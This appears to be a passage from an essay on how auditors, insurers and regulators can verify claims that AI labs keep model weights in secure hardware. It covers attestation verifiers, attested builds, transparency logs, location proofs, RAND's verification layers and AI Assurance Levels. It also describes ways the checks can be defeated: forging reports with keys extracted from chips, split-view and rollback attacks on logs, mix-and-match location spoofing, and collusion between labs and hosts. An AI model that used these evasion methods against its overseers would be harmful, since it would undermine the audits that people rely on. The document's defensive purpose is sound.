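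Britain's Competition and Markets Authority was more relaxed. It decided in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not enough control to count as a merger. The US Justice Department proposed in November 2024 to make Google sell its Anthropic shares, but dropped the proposal the following March. A lab might cite such decisions as evidence that its host is independent. They show only that the host didn't control the lab at the time, and they predate most of the money in the table.

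The most direct evidence about inspectors who depend on the companies they inspect comes from outside computing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned some auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. These auditors also knew that others might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

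The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the money alone. The old auditors also depended on factories for their living, while NVIDIA doesn't depend on any one lab. Amazon and Google are closer to the old auditors, since they stand to collect up to a decade of rent from the lab and each holds shares in it worth more than $140 billion at the offer price.

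## Ways to depend less on any one party

An outsider who doubts a lab's partners can take over some of their work or give it to somebody with no stake in the lab. Regulators can also require public records, so that a vendor or host can't deceive one auditor without leaving evidence that everyone can see. These measures improve attestation but still rely on it, so the outsider must trust the chip vendor's root key unless they use checks that bypass the processor.

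### A verifier that the auditor controls

An auditor can check the raw attestation reports instead of accepting a signed pass from the host or the chip vendor. The auditor needs the vendor's certificates, the reference values and a program that compares them with the reports. Two open-source programs, Trustee and Veraison, do this for common platforms. An auditor who runs one doesn't have to trust the host's or vendor's verification service. The vendor still certifies the chips, and somebody still has to supply the reference values.

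Regulators who lack the staff to check the evidence themselves could share a neutral verifier. It would see evidence from several labs, so it could notice, for example, if two labs reported the same processor on the same day. Some hosts already let another company do the checking. According to NCC Group's *Public Report*, the version of Google's Confidential Space that the firm tested in spring 2025 works with Intel's verification service, though this still leaves Intel checking its own chips.

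The verifier can be attacked through the files it must read from the machine under test. *TrustMee* describes how Trustee and Veraison use a separate plugin for each platform. Trustee counts Intel and AMD machines, and Azure's versions of each, as four platforms. The plugins run as ordinary code inside the verifier and rely on large libraries such as OpenSSL, which has had certificate-handling bugs that let attackers run their own code. A bug in the plugin for one rarely used platform could therefore let a dishonest lab take over the whole verifier.

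The *TrustMee* prototype runs each platform's checking code in a sandbox, so a bug in that code can't affect the rest of the verifier. The machine under test sends or names the checking program along with its evidence. The verifier runs the program and includes its hash in the signed result, so the auditor can see which code produced the pass. In the researchers' tests, this was as fast as Trustee on Intel machines and added less than 3 milliseconds on AMD. But a lab could send a checking program that accepts anything, so the auditor needs a list of approved hashes from a source other than the lab.

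### Software that outsiders can rebuild

If a build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always gives the same binary, an outsider needn't trust the operator's reference value for cloud firmware or the lab's for its serving software. The outsider still depends on the chip's signature, on the compiler, and on somebody having read the code. Among the cloud machines that Eisoldt and colleagues compared, only AWS's had reproducible firmware.

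Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that a verifier can also compute the reference value for closed software if the developer publishes the binary. Labs are unlikely to publish even the binary of the software that serves their best models, so Imamura proposes a way to test it without publishing it:

1. The lab gives its source code to an attested build machine. The machine compiles the code and signs a statement that links the hash of the source to the measurement of the binary.
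2. The lab gives the same source to an attested audit machine, which runs a set of automated tests. It signs a statement that links the hash of the source to the test results.
3. The lab installs the binary on its servers.
4. The outsider checks that the server's measurement matches the one in the build statement, and that both statements contain the same hashes for the source and the build settings.

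The outsider learns, without seeing the source code, that the running program was built from the code that produced those test results. The programs on the build and audit machines have to be public, or the outsider would again be trusting a hash of a program they can't inspect.

The idea of an attested build comes from earlier work by Hugenroth and colleagues. Imamura's own prototype covers the audit by running Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes in Python code, inside Intel's SGX. Code written deliberately to export the weights might contain none of these mistakes, so a regulator would want much stronger tests.

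The regulator should also choose the tests. Imamura warns that a developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones. The security analysis excludes physical attacks on the hardware, and a lab that had extracted a signing key from one of its own processors could forge both statements. The build and audit machines should therefore be in a building that neither the lab nor its host controls.

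### Public logs of approved software

The vendor, operator or lab records each release's hash in a public log before using the release, and verifiers reject any measurement that isn't in the log. This discourages special builds for a single customer, as Google's public store of firmware hashes does.

Such logs usually use a Merkle tree. The log's software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until one hash is left. This final hash depends on every entry, so changing or deleting an old entry changes it. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each step from that entry to the final hash. For a log with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, that takes only 20 hashes.

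*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks that this mathematics doesn't stop. In a split view, the operator keeps two logs and shows different readers different ones. In a rollback, the operator shows an old copy that lacks the latest entries. A dishonest host could use a split view to list a special build only in the regulator's copy, where no researcher would see it. Readers can catch a split view by comparing final hashes with one another, or by relying on independent witnesses to compare them.

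Shiina and colleagues built a different defence, in which the log's program runs in a trusted execution environment and keeps track of the latest state itself. A provider could still run two genuine copies of the program, and both would pass attestation. Each copy therefore generates its own key, and the AI service stays tied to the log with one particular key. Users check that the records they read come from that log.

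The system logs every piece of a user's data before it leaves the protected machine. Logging added 0.44% to task time on a benchmark for AI agents run with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. A key broker could likewise release the key to the weights only after the log had confirmed an entry naming the machine and its measurement. An auditor would then have a complete list of the broker's releases, but the list would not cover any copies the lab kept elsewhere.

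This design requires trust in the hardware makers, so an outsider who suspects the chip vendor would do better to rely on witnesses in several countries. The technology for that is mature, since web browsers have used public logs of website certificates for years. Google already keeps a public ledger for Private AI Compute.

With a log, a vendor has to approve software in public. The vendor can still approve bad software, so the log helps only if someone examines the entries.

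### Open designs for the root of trust

Chip vendors don't publish their full designs, but two projects publish designs for the part that holds a chip's keys and measures its firmware. One of them, Caliptra, is a block that designers can build into larger chips. The project publishes its specification, hardware source code and firmware. *Caliptra* (2025), slides from CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project, lists processors, GPUs and storage drives among the block's targets.

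AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra in 2022 and settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. If each company has one vote, three of the four must agree, so no founder can force through or block a change alone.

An open root-of-trust design lets outsiders check how the block works, but they must still trust the vendor that the chip contains it. CHIPS Alliance's specification for Caliptra, an open root of trust, doesn't cover integrating it into silicon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper on how rival states could check each other, warns that an open root of trust could be a decoy that the rest of the chip doesn't use. The design of the memory encryption that protects the weights can also remain secret, and the vendor could still certify a false key.

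Microsoft, one of Caliptra's founders, says that chip makers have broadly adopted it since version 1.0. Microsoft has an interest in making that claim, and an auditor still needs to know whether the particular processor and GPU that hold the weights include Caliptra.

OpenTitan is another open-source root of trust. Bellemare cites it among the work towards chips that outsiders can verify. The AMD, Intel and NVIDIA certificate chains that an auditor encounters today don't start from OpenTitan.

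In 2025, the RAND researchers still considered getting well-vetted open designs adopted in leading AI chips an unsolved problem. Open designs also don't help with chips already in use. The researchers estimate that replacing 4 million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Proving which data centre a machine is in

An attestation doesn't show where the processor is, so a customer might think a model is running in a guarded data centre when it is in a building where the operator can attack the hardware undisturbed. *Proof of Cloud* presents Data Center Execution Assurance, a protocol that adds evidence about the location. The evidence comes from a second root of trust, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) that the cloud provider has certified as its own.

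The protocol works with a confidential virtual machine that the cloud manages, or with a whole server that a tenant rents and fills with its own host software. The researchers built the whole-server version on Google's Intel machines, where it has to withstand a tenant who controls everything beneath the virtual machine:

1. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the identity key inside the server's TPM. The certificate shows that this TPM belongs to a machine in the provider's data centre.
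2. As the server starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware and the host's operating system in its registers. An Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology then measures the hypervisor, the program that provides virtual TPMs and a small attestation program, and adds those hashes to two further registers.
3. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those two registers hold the approved values. A host with altered software can't use it. The physical TPM signs a hash of the new key, which connects it to the provider's certificate.
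4. The confidential virtual machine puts the same hash into the data field of its Intel quote.
5. The verifier sends a random number and gets back the Intel quote and a signed statement from the virtual TPM. It checks that both are fresh, that one chain of certificates leads to Intel and the other to the cloud provider, that the hash in the quote belongs to the key that signed the TPM's statement, and that the two sets of software measurements agree.

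Matching measurements can't identify a machine, because two servers running the same software produce the same values. The provider's certificate identifies the server, and the hash of the signing key ties the virtual machine to that server.

The researchers designed these links to prevent what they call a mix-and-match attack, in which the attacker runs the virtual machine on hardware at home and forwards every TPM request to an honest server in a real data centre. Both signatures would be genuine but come from different machines. The researchers formally prove that any evidence the verifier accepts came from a single machine, even when the attacker controls all the host's software.

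The proof assumes that nobody can forge an Intel signature and that the provider's building is secure. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who has already extracted a signing key from an Intel server, as researchers did in 2025.

The researchers measured the delay by running each operation 500 times. Getting a signed statement took about 0.3 seconds from a virtual TPM and 0.55 from a physical one. Getting the Intel quote took about 0.05 seconds on Google's managed service and 1.1 on a separate bare-metal server. Comparing the records took another 0.2 seconds. The total ranges from about 0.55 seconds, which the paper rounds to 0.6, to about 1.85 seconds. Even the longest delay would not matter to a key broker that checks a server when the server starts.

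The researchers compared five clouds and found that few could support the protocol. Only Google offered what both versions need. AWS had no Intel TDX machines, and the protocol doesn't yet work on AMD's processors, which record the software present at launch but not what loads afterwards.

A simpler check, which confirms who owns the server, is already available. Flashbots, a blockchain company that employs several of the protocol's designers, explains that every Intel TDX quote includes an identifier for the server, and that Google now has a public registry where anyone can look up whether the server is Google's. Intel offers a similar scheme, in which a server's owner signs a statement of ownership. These checks don't show what software the machine's host runs. Google's registry would also expose a forger who used a key stolen from a server outside Google, because that server's identifier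 wouldn't be listed, but it wouldn't expose one who used a key stolen from one of Google's own servers.

Companies other than the host can also keep such a registry. zkVerify (2025), a member of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, reports that several blockchain projects jointly checked five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, using random challenges and sharing hashes to compare results. This is a member's account of a very small trial.

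In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) argue that attestation has always relied on a trustworthy data centre and that this trust should become explicit and checkable. Their protocol makes it explicit by treating the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", because, they reason, the provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain from a physical attack.

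That is reasonable for a bank that rents servers, but much less so when the provider owns part of the lab. If Anthropic's weights are on Google's machines, a proof of location shows that they are in a building run by one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. The proof would still help against a thief or a lab that secretly ran its model somewhere else, but not against a host that helps the lab. In the managed version, the provider both runs and certifies the virtual TPM. A lab with its own data centres would sign the evidence about its own location.

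*Proof of Cloud* also suggests a version that would suit a regulator better, in which a trusted authority certifies machines on a company's own premises, using tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records. If a regulator's inspector certified the TPM in each sealed server, the second root of trust would belong to someone who doesn't profit from the lab.

### When two signatures vouch for the same fact

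In this protocol, only the cloud provider vouches for the location. But Intel's quote and the TPM both record the software, so somebody who wanted to fake those measurements would need both to be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor has a 2% doubt about each root. If the doubts are fully independent, the chance that both are false is:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

Now add a 1% chance of one cause that makes both false at once, such as a government that can compel both companies or a factory that makes both chips. The two roots can still fail separately in the remaining 99% of cases, so the chance becomes:

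0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0004 = 0.0104, or about 1%.

The shared cause makes a double failure 26 times as likely as it would be if the roots failed independently, raising the chance to 1.04%. Using more trustworthy companies barely reduces it. If the auditor's doubt about each root fell from 2% to 1%, the chance would still be 1.01%. With a third root subject to the same shared cause, the chance of all three failing would be about 1.00%. Halving the probability of the shared cause would cut the chance of a double failure to 0.54%.

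An auditor choosing a second root of trust should therefore look for one that has little in common with the first. Two American companies are subject to the same government, and AMD and NVIDIA also share a chip manufacturer. A less polished root run by a foreign inspectorate could add more assurance than one run by another large American company.

### Checks that don't rely on the processor

The RAND working paper goes further and looks for evidence that would hold up even if the chips gave false reports. It proposes six layers of checks, each meant to verify compliance without the others. The researchers designed the layers for agreements between states on very large AI projects, with thousands of chips running for months, so some suit weight custody better than others. They published the paper in 2025 to invite comments before formal peer review.

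| Layer | What it checks | How ready the RAND researchers consider it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip's own signed record of its work | Versions exist, but the researchers expect them to be hackable; stronger ones may need new chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Needs research, and the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Needs research, new devices and trusted computers for the analysis |
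| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | What employees reveal under questioning | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | What states find out by their own means | In use for other agreements, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

The researchers conclude that the technical layers could probably be evaded until there is substantial progress, and that most of the specific problems were getting little attention in early 2025. They identified $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of devices that would monitor chips from outside, and another $2–10 million that funders had announced for related work.

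**Comparing chips with their design.** Before trusting a chip's own security features, an inspector would take a random sample of chips, strip off their layers one at a time and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. They would then compare the images with the layout the vendor disclosed, and check that the layout matches the circuit the vendor claims to have designed.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so imaging one is slow. The researchers suggest using many copies of the chip, stripping each one to a different layer and scanning them all at once. An inspector could also examine only the part that holds the keys. Rerunning the vendor's design software to check the layout would be harder, because it can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores and may give a slightly different result each time. The memory that holds the first boot code needs scanning too, since malicious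 firmware could misreport itself.

This would remove much of the need to trust the designer and the factory, if the vendor agreed to disclose the design. The researchers consider it technically ambitious. Like Bellemare's version, it would probably miss a single altered chip, and it can't reveal a copied key. The researchers suggest limiting what a vendor could do with its keys by revoking its authority to approve firmware and giving that authority to the verifier.

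**Network taps.** A tap is a device that records a random sample of the data passing between parts of a computer cluster. Both sides would examine its design before installation to make sure that it wouldn't leak the lab's secrets or give the verifier false records. Software would then compare the recorded traffic with the work the lab had declared, but nobody has fully worked out how to do this. Taps with access to all the traffic between AI chips would also require changes to proprietary hardware, and the verifier would need either unencrypted traffic or the key. The need to read the traffic conflicts with the encrypted links that protect weights on NVIDIA's newer servers.

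A cruder device might do more for custody. A tap on the building's outgoing connections could count the data leaving without reading it. If a model's weights are 1 terabyte and the connection carries at most 10 megabits a second, sending a full copy would take at least 800,000 seconds (8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second), or a little over nine days. The tap would show a long, steady flow that the lab would have to explain. It wouldn't detect weights carried out on a hard drive.

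**Analog sensors.** Power meters and similar sensors could show whether the chips were doing more work than the lab had declared. Trusted computers would also rerun random pieces of the declared work to check whether the results roughly matched. The researchers expect sizeable errors, because a chip's activity has to be inferred from outside, and a lab might find ways to fake the work. Copying a file takes almost no computing, so sensors would give an auditor very little evidence of theft. They would be better at detecting unreported use of the model on the lab's declared machines.

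**Whistleblowers and interviews.** A whistleblower programme needs no new hardware. The RAND researchers suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the verifier, so they can recognise false claims. Verifiers would meet employees regularly in person, making it harder for a company to silence its staff. They could also offer anonymity or rewards. In interviews, employees who had agreed to lie might contradict one another. Both sides would agree on a narrow set of questions in advance to protect trade secrets. The researchers advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

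Nobody knows how well these methods would work, since that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are. Large AI projects involve many people. The researchers counted 287 names on the published contributor list for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But copying weights or signing one false certificate might take only two or three people, and the researchers acknowledge that a violator could use a small, carefully chosen group. They also expect AI to reduce the number of people such projects need.

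A conspiracy to tamper with hardware is easier to expose this way. One person with manufacturing experience told the researchers that many people would normally notice a change to an existing chip's design, because the process requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

The most useful witnesses for a custody claim may be people not on those contributor lists: the technicians who can open the servers, the host's staff who assign work to machines, and the vendor's staff who issue certificates. A programme open only to the lab's own employees would exclude them, so a regulator should require the lab to extend it by contract to staff at its host and chip vendors.

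## Deciding whether the remaining trust is acceptable

An auditor who has used every available safeguard must still trust somebody. Whether that is acceptable depends on how certain the relying party needs to be. Financial auditors state how much confidence each conclusion deserves, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for audits of companies that build the most advanced AI.

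### The four AI Assurance Levels

AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a short check of one system to continuous oversight of a whole company. At the lowest level, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value, while at the highest they assume it may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Estimated cost | Ready, as of January 2026 |
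|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Test one system for a few weeks or months, read selected documents and interview key staff | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Spend months reproducing some of the company's tests, sampling its logs and interviewing staff in several departments | Problems in anything they didn't sample, undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
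| AAL-3, high assurance | Monitor the company for years, with the right to examine any system or decision | Collusion among several parties, a compromised hardware supply chain, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Watch continuously for deception, with unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | Entirely new ways of cheating, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

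The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier AI developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Auditors at these levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud, including collusion between a lab and its host.

The independence rules get stricter at each level. At AAL-1, auditors must do little more than disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between the auditor and the company, and requires audit firms to earn revenue from a range of clients. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body can inspect it. AAL-4 calls for several teams with no shared dependencies, and probably government involvement.

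These rules cover only the auditors. The same questions should apply to the chip vendor and the host, because auditors of a custody claim rely on signatures from both. Two audit teams that both use Intel's verification service share a dependency, even if they have no other connection.

Hardware attestation appears only in the description of AAL-4, alongside unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, destructive testing of sample chips, and attacks by specialists on the verification system to find weaknesses. Attested servers alone don't establish AAL-4, because the level depends on what the auditors have ruled out. At AAL-3, collusion among several parties and compromised hardware remain possible. A custody claim that relies on the vendor and operator being honest doesn't rule these out either, so it can't rank above AAL-3.

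Most custody claims would rank lower, though the comparison is approximate because the levels describe audits of whole companies. If a lab shows a signed pass from a verification service that it chose, the outsider is largely taking the lab's word, as at AAL-1. If an auditor spends months checking raw reports and rebuilding the serving software, the evidence is comparable to that at AAL-2. To reach AAL-3, the auditor would need continuous access to every place where the lab keeps weights, including its training systems.

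Training systems matter because a correct finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and give the example of a company that secures its public product well but leaves its weight storage and training systems exposed. Labs also keep many versions of a model, and sometimes transfer custom versions to a customer's data centre. A custody claim about the flagship model's servers could be true while a nearly identical version is stored on an ordinary disk.

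### Three views of what is enough

People who build attestation systems usually compare them with an unverified promise. The Trusted Computing Group says today's machines handle models and data "too valuable to trust on faith alone". According to *Double Blind Evals*, open software on protected hardware can offer outsiders an "extraordinary guarantee", barring collusion.

Attestation can fairly be compared with a bare promise, because that is what outsiders usually get. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document confidential inference (running a model inside a TEE). Google sells confidential machines but doesn't offer this protection through its Gemini API. The survey attributes these gaps to product decisions, since the technology exists. A lab that gave an auditor its raw attestations would therefore offer more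 than these companies document. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, this evidence could prove that the expected model has loaded and that nobody has altered the code, if the chip's designer and manufacturer are trustworthy.

*Double Blind Evals* accepts that users must trust AMD or Intel for firmware that outsiders can't rebuild. But it argues this firmware is identical for every user, so an operator can't vary it to target one victim. The argument is good against an operator acting alone but fails against the vendor, because AMD can apparently sign two firmware builds with the same version number.

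deeglaze, the Google engineer behind *Move fast, make shit*, sees the technology mainly as a way to stop trusted hosts from quietly obeying secret orders. If a government forced a host to install a backdoor for everyone, the host could make the service noticeably worse. It could also publish the source code, since in the engineer's view only authoritarian governments can force a company to publish false statements. These signals would protect customers who pay attention. They would do little for a regulator if the only customer affected was a lab that welcomed the backdoor.

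Other researchers want attestation to be one of several sources of evidence. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) concludes that it "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", because outsiders must trust the chip vendor and the verifier. It suggests combining attestation with methods that check the computation itself, such as a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. Someone with a stolen signing key could forge the attestation but not the proof. For weight custody, however, the proof adds little, because a model gives the same answers whether or not somebody has copied it.

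*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also treats chip features as one layer among several, including outside sensors and staff testimony. Ansari rates TEE attestation a strong fit for domestic regulation and voluntary self-regulation, but usable only with caveats between states. Ansari judged that it needed more research before regulators could rely on it, partly because of a single-GPU limit that NVIDIA's current servers no longer have.

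Researchers who study agreements between rival states ask for much more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre that both sides trust, perhaps in a neutral country, where they could rerun samples of each other's work. Both would need confidence that no company in the supply chain, including NVIDIA, TSMC and the memory maker Micron, had put a weakness in the chips. The paper says this might take years of collaboration, and that processors with open designs are far slower than leading AI chips. It adds that hardware backdoors aren't necessarily a concern in most security situations, and that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with insecure chips.

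*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building a mechanism into AI chips to act as a trusted third party between states. It would check compliance and report only the result, so neither side would have to reveal technical secrets. Both states would still have to trust whoever designed and built the mechanism, which is why the treaty researchers want the two sides to vet such devices together.

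### Where the views really differ

These researchers all agree on what a signature proves, but they disagree about whether anyone would notice misconduct, and they have different relying parties in mind.

Supporters of attestation expect misconduct to leave traces, but treaty researchers assume that a government could direct the chip designer, the factory, the cloud and the lab together, so that every record an inspector saw would agree. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can support each other, points out that nothing in the attestation protocol prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from giving a fake machine a valid attestation. An ordinary user might be reassured that this wouldn't necessarily let them read data in a TEE that is already running. But an honest lab's key broker might send the key to the fake machine, and a dishonest lab could show the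 fake machine to a regulator as evidence.

Both sides are right about some kinds of misconduct, because only some lies leave traces. For each party in a claim, an auditor should therefore ask what would look different if that party lied, and who would see it.

The relying party matters because a mistake costs some people more than others. Suppose that accepting a false claim would cost a relying party A, that refusing a true one would cost R, and that its doubt about the claim is p. Accepting then has an expected cost of p × A, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. Accepting is the better choice when:

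p < R ÷ (A + R)

With invented costs, the limits might be:

- **Insurer:** a false claim costs 9 times as much as a lost client, so the limit is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%.
- **Home regulator:** a false claim costs 19 times as much as wrongly stopping a service, so the limit is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%.
- **Rival state:** a false claim costs 99 times as much as a missed agreement, so the limit is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%.

For the rented server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs, the invented risks left a total doubt of about 5.9% after a source code review. The insurer should accept the claim, but the regulator should refuse it by a narrow margin. The rival state should refuse the claim even if it accepts these figures, and it would probably put the risk of vendor misconduct much higher.

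The three judgements below cover only the servers the lab has declared, not copies of the weights elsewhere. They also assume the auditor has reviewed and rebuilt the serving software.

### A lab that rents from a cloud with no stake in it

Suppose a lab rents whole servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and is too small a customer for the cloud provider to care much about losing it. Intel could certify a server that doesn't exist, NVIDIA could do the same for a GPU, and the cloud provider could tamper with a real machine, all without the auditor noticing. But none of them has much reason to do so on behalf of an ordinary customer.

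The easiest way to defeat the claim may need no collusion. If the auditor accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, the lab can buy the same kind of server, extract the signing key on its own premises, as researchers did in 2025, and use it to forge reports. The auditor would then be wrong even if Intel, NVIDIA and the host were all honest.

The most useful measure is a fixed list of the processors in sealed servers, which the host should send directly to the auditor. To cheat, the lab would then need a key from one of those servers, so it would have to bribe a technician, and the inspector would have to miss the broken seal. The host can also accept a duty to report suspicious events. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a cloud provider should notice violations sooner than an outside verifier, so a failure to report one might indicate complicity.

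The 5.9% estimate leaves out the workshop attack, so it is reasonable with the list in place but too low without it. If the seals cut the doubt about the operator from 2% to 0.5%, the total falls to about 4.4%, which is within the regulator's limit.

### A lab on the cloud and chips of a major investor

When Anthropic runs a model on Trainium chips in AWS, Amazon is the chip designer, the host and the signer of the software evidence, as well as an Anthropic shareholder. It could lie as designer, host or signer without an outsider noticing, though nothing suggests that it has.

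The easiest forgery would need a few Amazon employees who could sign a false statement, but it would be easier still to answer an auditor's question vaguely.

The regulator's limit on total doubt is 5%, so if the doubt about the lab's software is 2%, the doubt about Amazon can be at most about 3%. Amazon's reputation might justify a figure that low, since a forgery would alarm its other cloud customers. The attestation can't justify it, because Amazon produced the attestation. Auditors should treat evidence signed only by a shareholder much as they treat a written statement from the company's own managers.

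The most useful measure is a second root of trust controlled by someone with no shares in the lab, such as a regulator's inspector who certifies the TPMs in sealed servers. To go undetected, a false signature from AWS would then have to match a record Amazon didn't control, which would require tampering with a sealed machine. The second root wouldn't reveal a hidden function in the Trainium chip, so the regulator would still have to trust Amazon about the chip. The lab could instead move the weights to a host and processor vendor that own no shares in the lab.

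### A lab on its own chips in its own buildings

If Google made a custody claim about its own TPU servers, only Google's honesty would matter. Google could make a false claim with just a management decision and a few employees to carry it out, without help from outside the company.

If controls like those in Google's Private AI Compute protected the weights, attestation would be good evidence that a thief or a rogue employee would have a hard time taking them. It would not be evidence that Google as a whole was honest, because the check would pass either way.

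Ansari distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced groups and nation-states, and expects commercial actors to cheat mostly through software. That is too optimistic for a company that designs its own processors, which would know where the keys are and could attack the hardware far more easily than an ordinary business.

Staff testimony, combined with unannounced inspections, would help the regulator most, because the lab signs all the technical evidence but not what employees tell inspectors in private. However, managers might need only two or three loyal people to deceive the regulator, so inspectors should also control a device that measures how much data leaves the building.

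### Verdicts for the three relying parties

| Arrangement | Insurer | Home regulator | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud with no stake in the lab | Accept for theft cover | Accept, with the processor list, the seals and a software review | Refuse |
| Cloud and chips of a major investor | Accept for theft by outsiders, with limits on losses that the lab or its investor caused | Refuse unless there is a second root or direct access to the investor's staff and records | Refuse |
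| The lab's own chips and buildings | Accept as evidence of care against theft, at a price that reflects the lack of outside evidence | Treat as the lab's own statement, and rely on inspections and staff | Refuse |

An insurer can accept weaker evidence because it can make the custody claim a condition of the policy, and may be able to refuse to pay if the lab lied. It would have to prove the lie, perhaps years later, so it should require the lab to store raw attestation reports and firmware hashes with a third party. It also has to check that the policy covers the loss. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI, while others sell cover specifically for it.

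A regulator can rely more on an ordinary vendor or host in its own country because it has legal power over them, unless its government has a reason to want a false answer.

Rival states could start with devices outside the processor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both sides use the same simple, open design, watch the devices being made, and take apart a random sample. Engineers could add some of these devices to chips already in use.

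Political agreement may take longer than the engineering. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries. But after their leaders met in September 2026, experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a way for the countries to notify each other of AI incidents, not comprehensive governance. Jointly vetted hardware would be a much larger step than such a channel, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

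### How to word a finding

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, along with anything the auditors left out and why. A finding about custody should also name the parties whose honesty it assumes. The following wording overstates what an auditor could know:

> Cryptographic proof from Intel and NVIDIA confirms that the Lab's model weights never leave secure hardware. We have verified this to AAL-4.

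A claim that the weights "never" left custody includes days that nobody checked and copies that nobody saw. The Intel and NVIDIA chips signed only a description of the software and hardware, so their signatures are not evidence of the lab's conduct. The claim also doesn't tell readers that it would be false if either vendor had lied. Using attestation doesn't raise an audit to AAL-4.

For the lab that rents from a cloud with no stake in it, a better finding would be:

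> From 1 March to 31 May 2027, we examined how the Lab protects the weights of Model M on 40 servers that it rents from the Host. The Host sent us the list of processors directly. On 12 days that we chose, we sent each server a new random number and checked the signed reports from its processors and GPUs with our own software. We also reviewed the serving software's source code, rebuilt it and found no function that exports the weights. On those 12 days, all 40 servers ran the software that we reviewed. The key broker's log shows no release of the key to any other machine. We offer moderate assurance, comparable to AAL-2, on this claim alone and did not audit the rest of the company. Our conclusion assumes that Intel and NVIDIA certified only genuine devices and signed no firmware that leaks data or misreports what is running. It also assumes that nobody tampered with the servers in a way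 that our seals and two inspections failed to reveal, that the key broker's log is complete, and that the Lab has no other copy of the key. Finally, it assumes that no government ordered Intel, NVIDIA, the Host or the Lab to make the evidence false. We asked all four, but the law may forbid them to tell us. We did not look for copies of the weights outside these servers, and the Lab had the weights in readable form when it finished training. This finding lapses on 30 November 2027, or earlier if the Lab changes the software, the servers or the Host, or if Intel or NVIDIA withdraws approval for the firmware.

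The expiry date follows a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues that findings list the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions change.

If the host is a major investor, the auditor should add: "The Host designed the chips, signed the evidence about the software and owns 15% of the Lab. We had no evidence about the software from a source independent of both companies." If the lab has its own chips and buildings, the auditor should add a stronger statement: "The Lab signed all the technical evidence. The evidence shows controls against theft by individual employees. We express no opinion on whether the Lab, acting as a company, falsified it."

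Most people will read only a summary. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company could publish one with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. The auditor should refuse to make that statement if the summary leaves out the assumptions, which can be stated briefly: "On the days we checked, these 40 servers protected Model M's weights as the Lab claims, provided that Intel, NVIDIA and the Host were honest. We did not look for copies elsewhere."

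A finding should also say who refused to cooperate. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company denies access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. If the lab won't share its raw reports, the auditor should write that it couldn't confirm the claim and explain why. When the evidence is only ambiguous, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests first asking for clarification, then running a focused investigation, then making more intrusive checks, and finally pausing the machines temporarily or imposing partial penalties.
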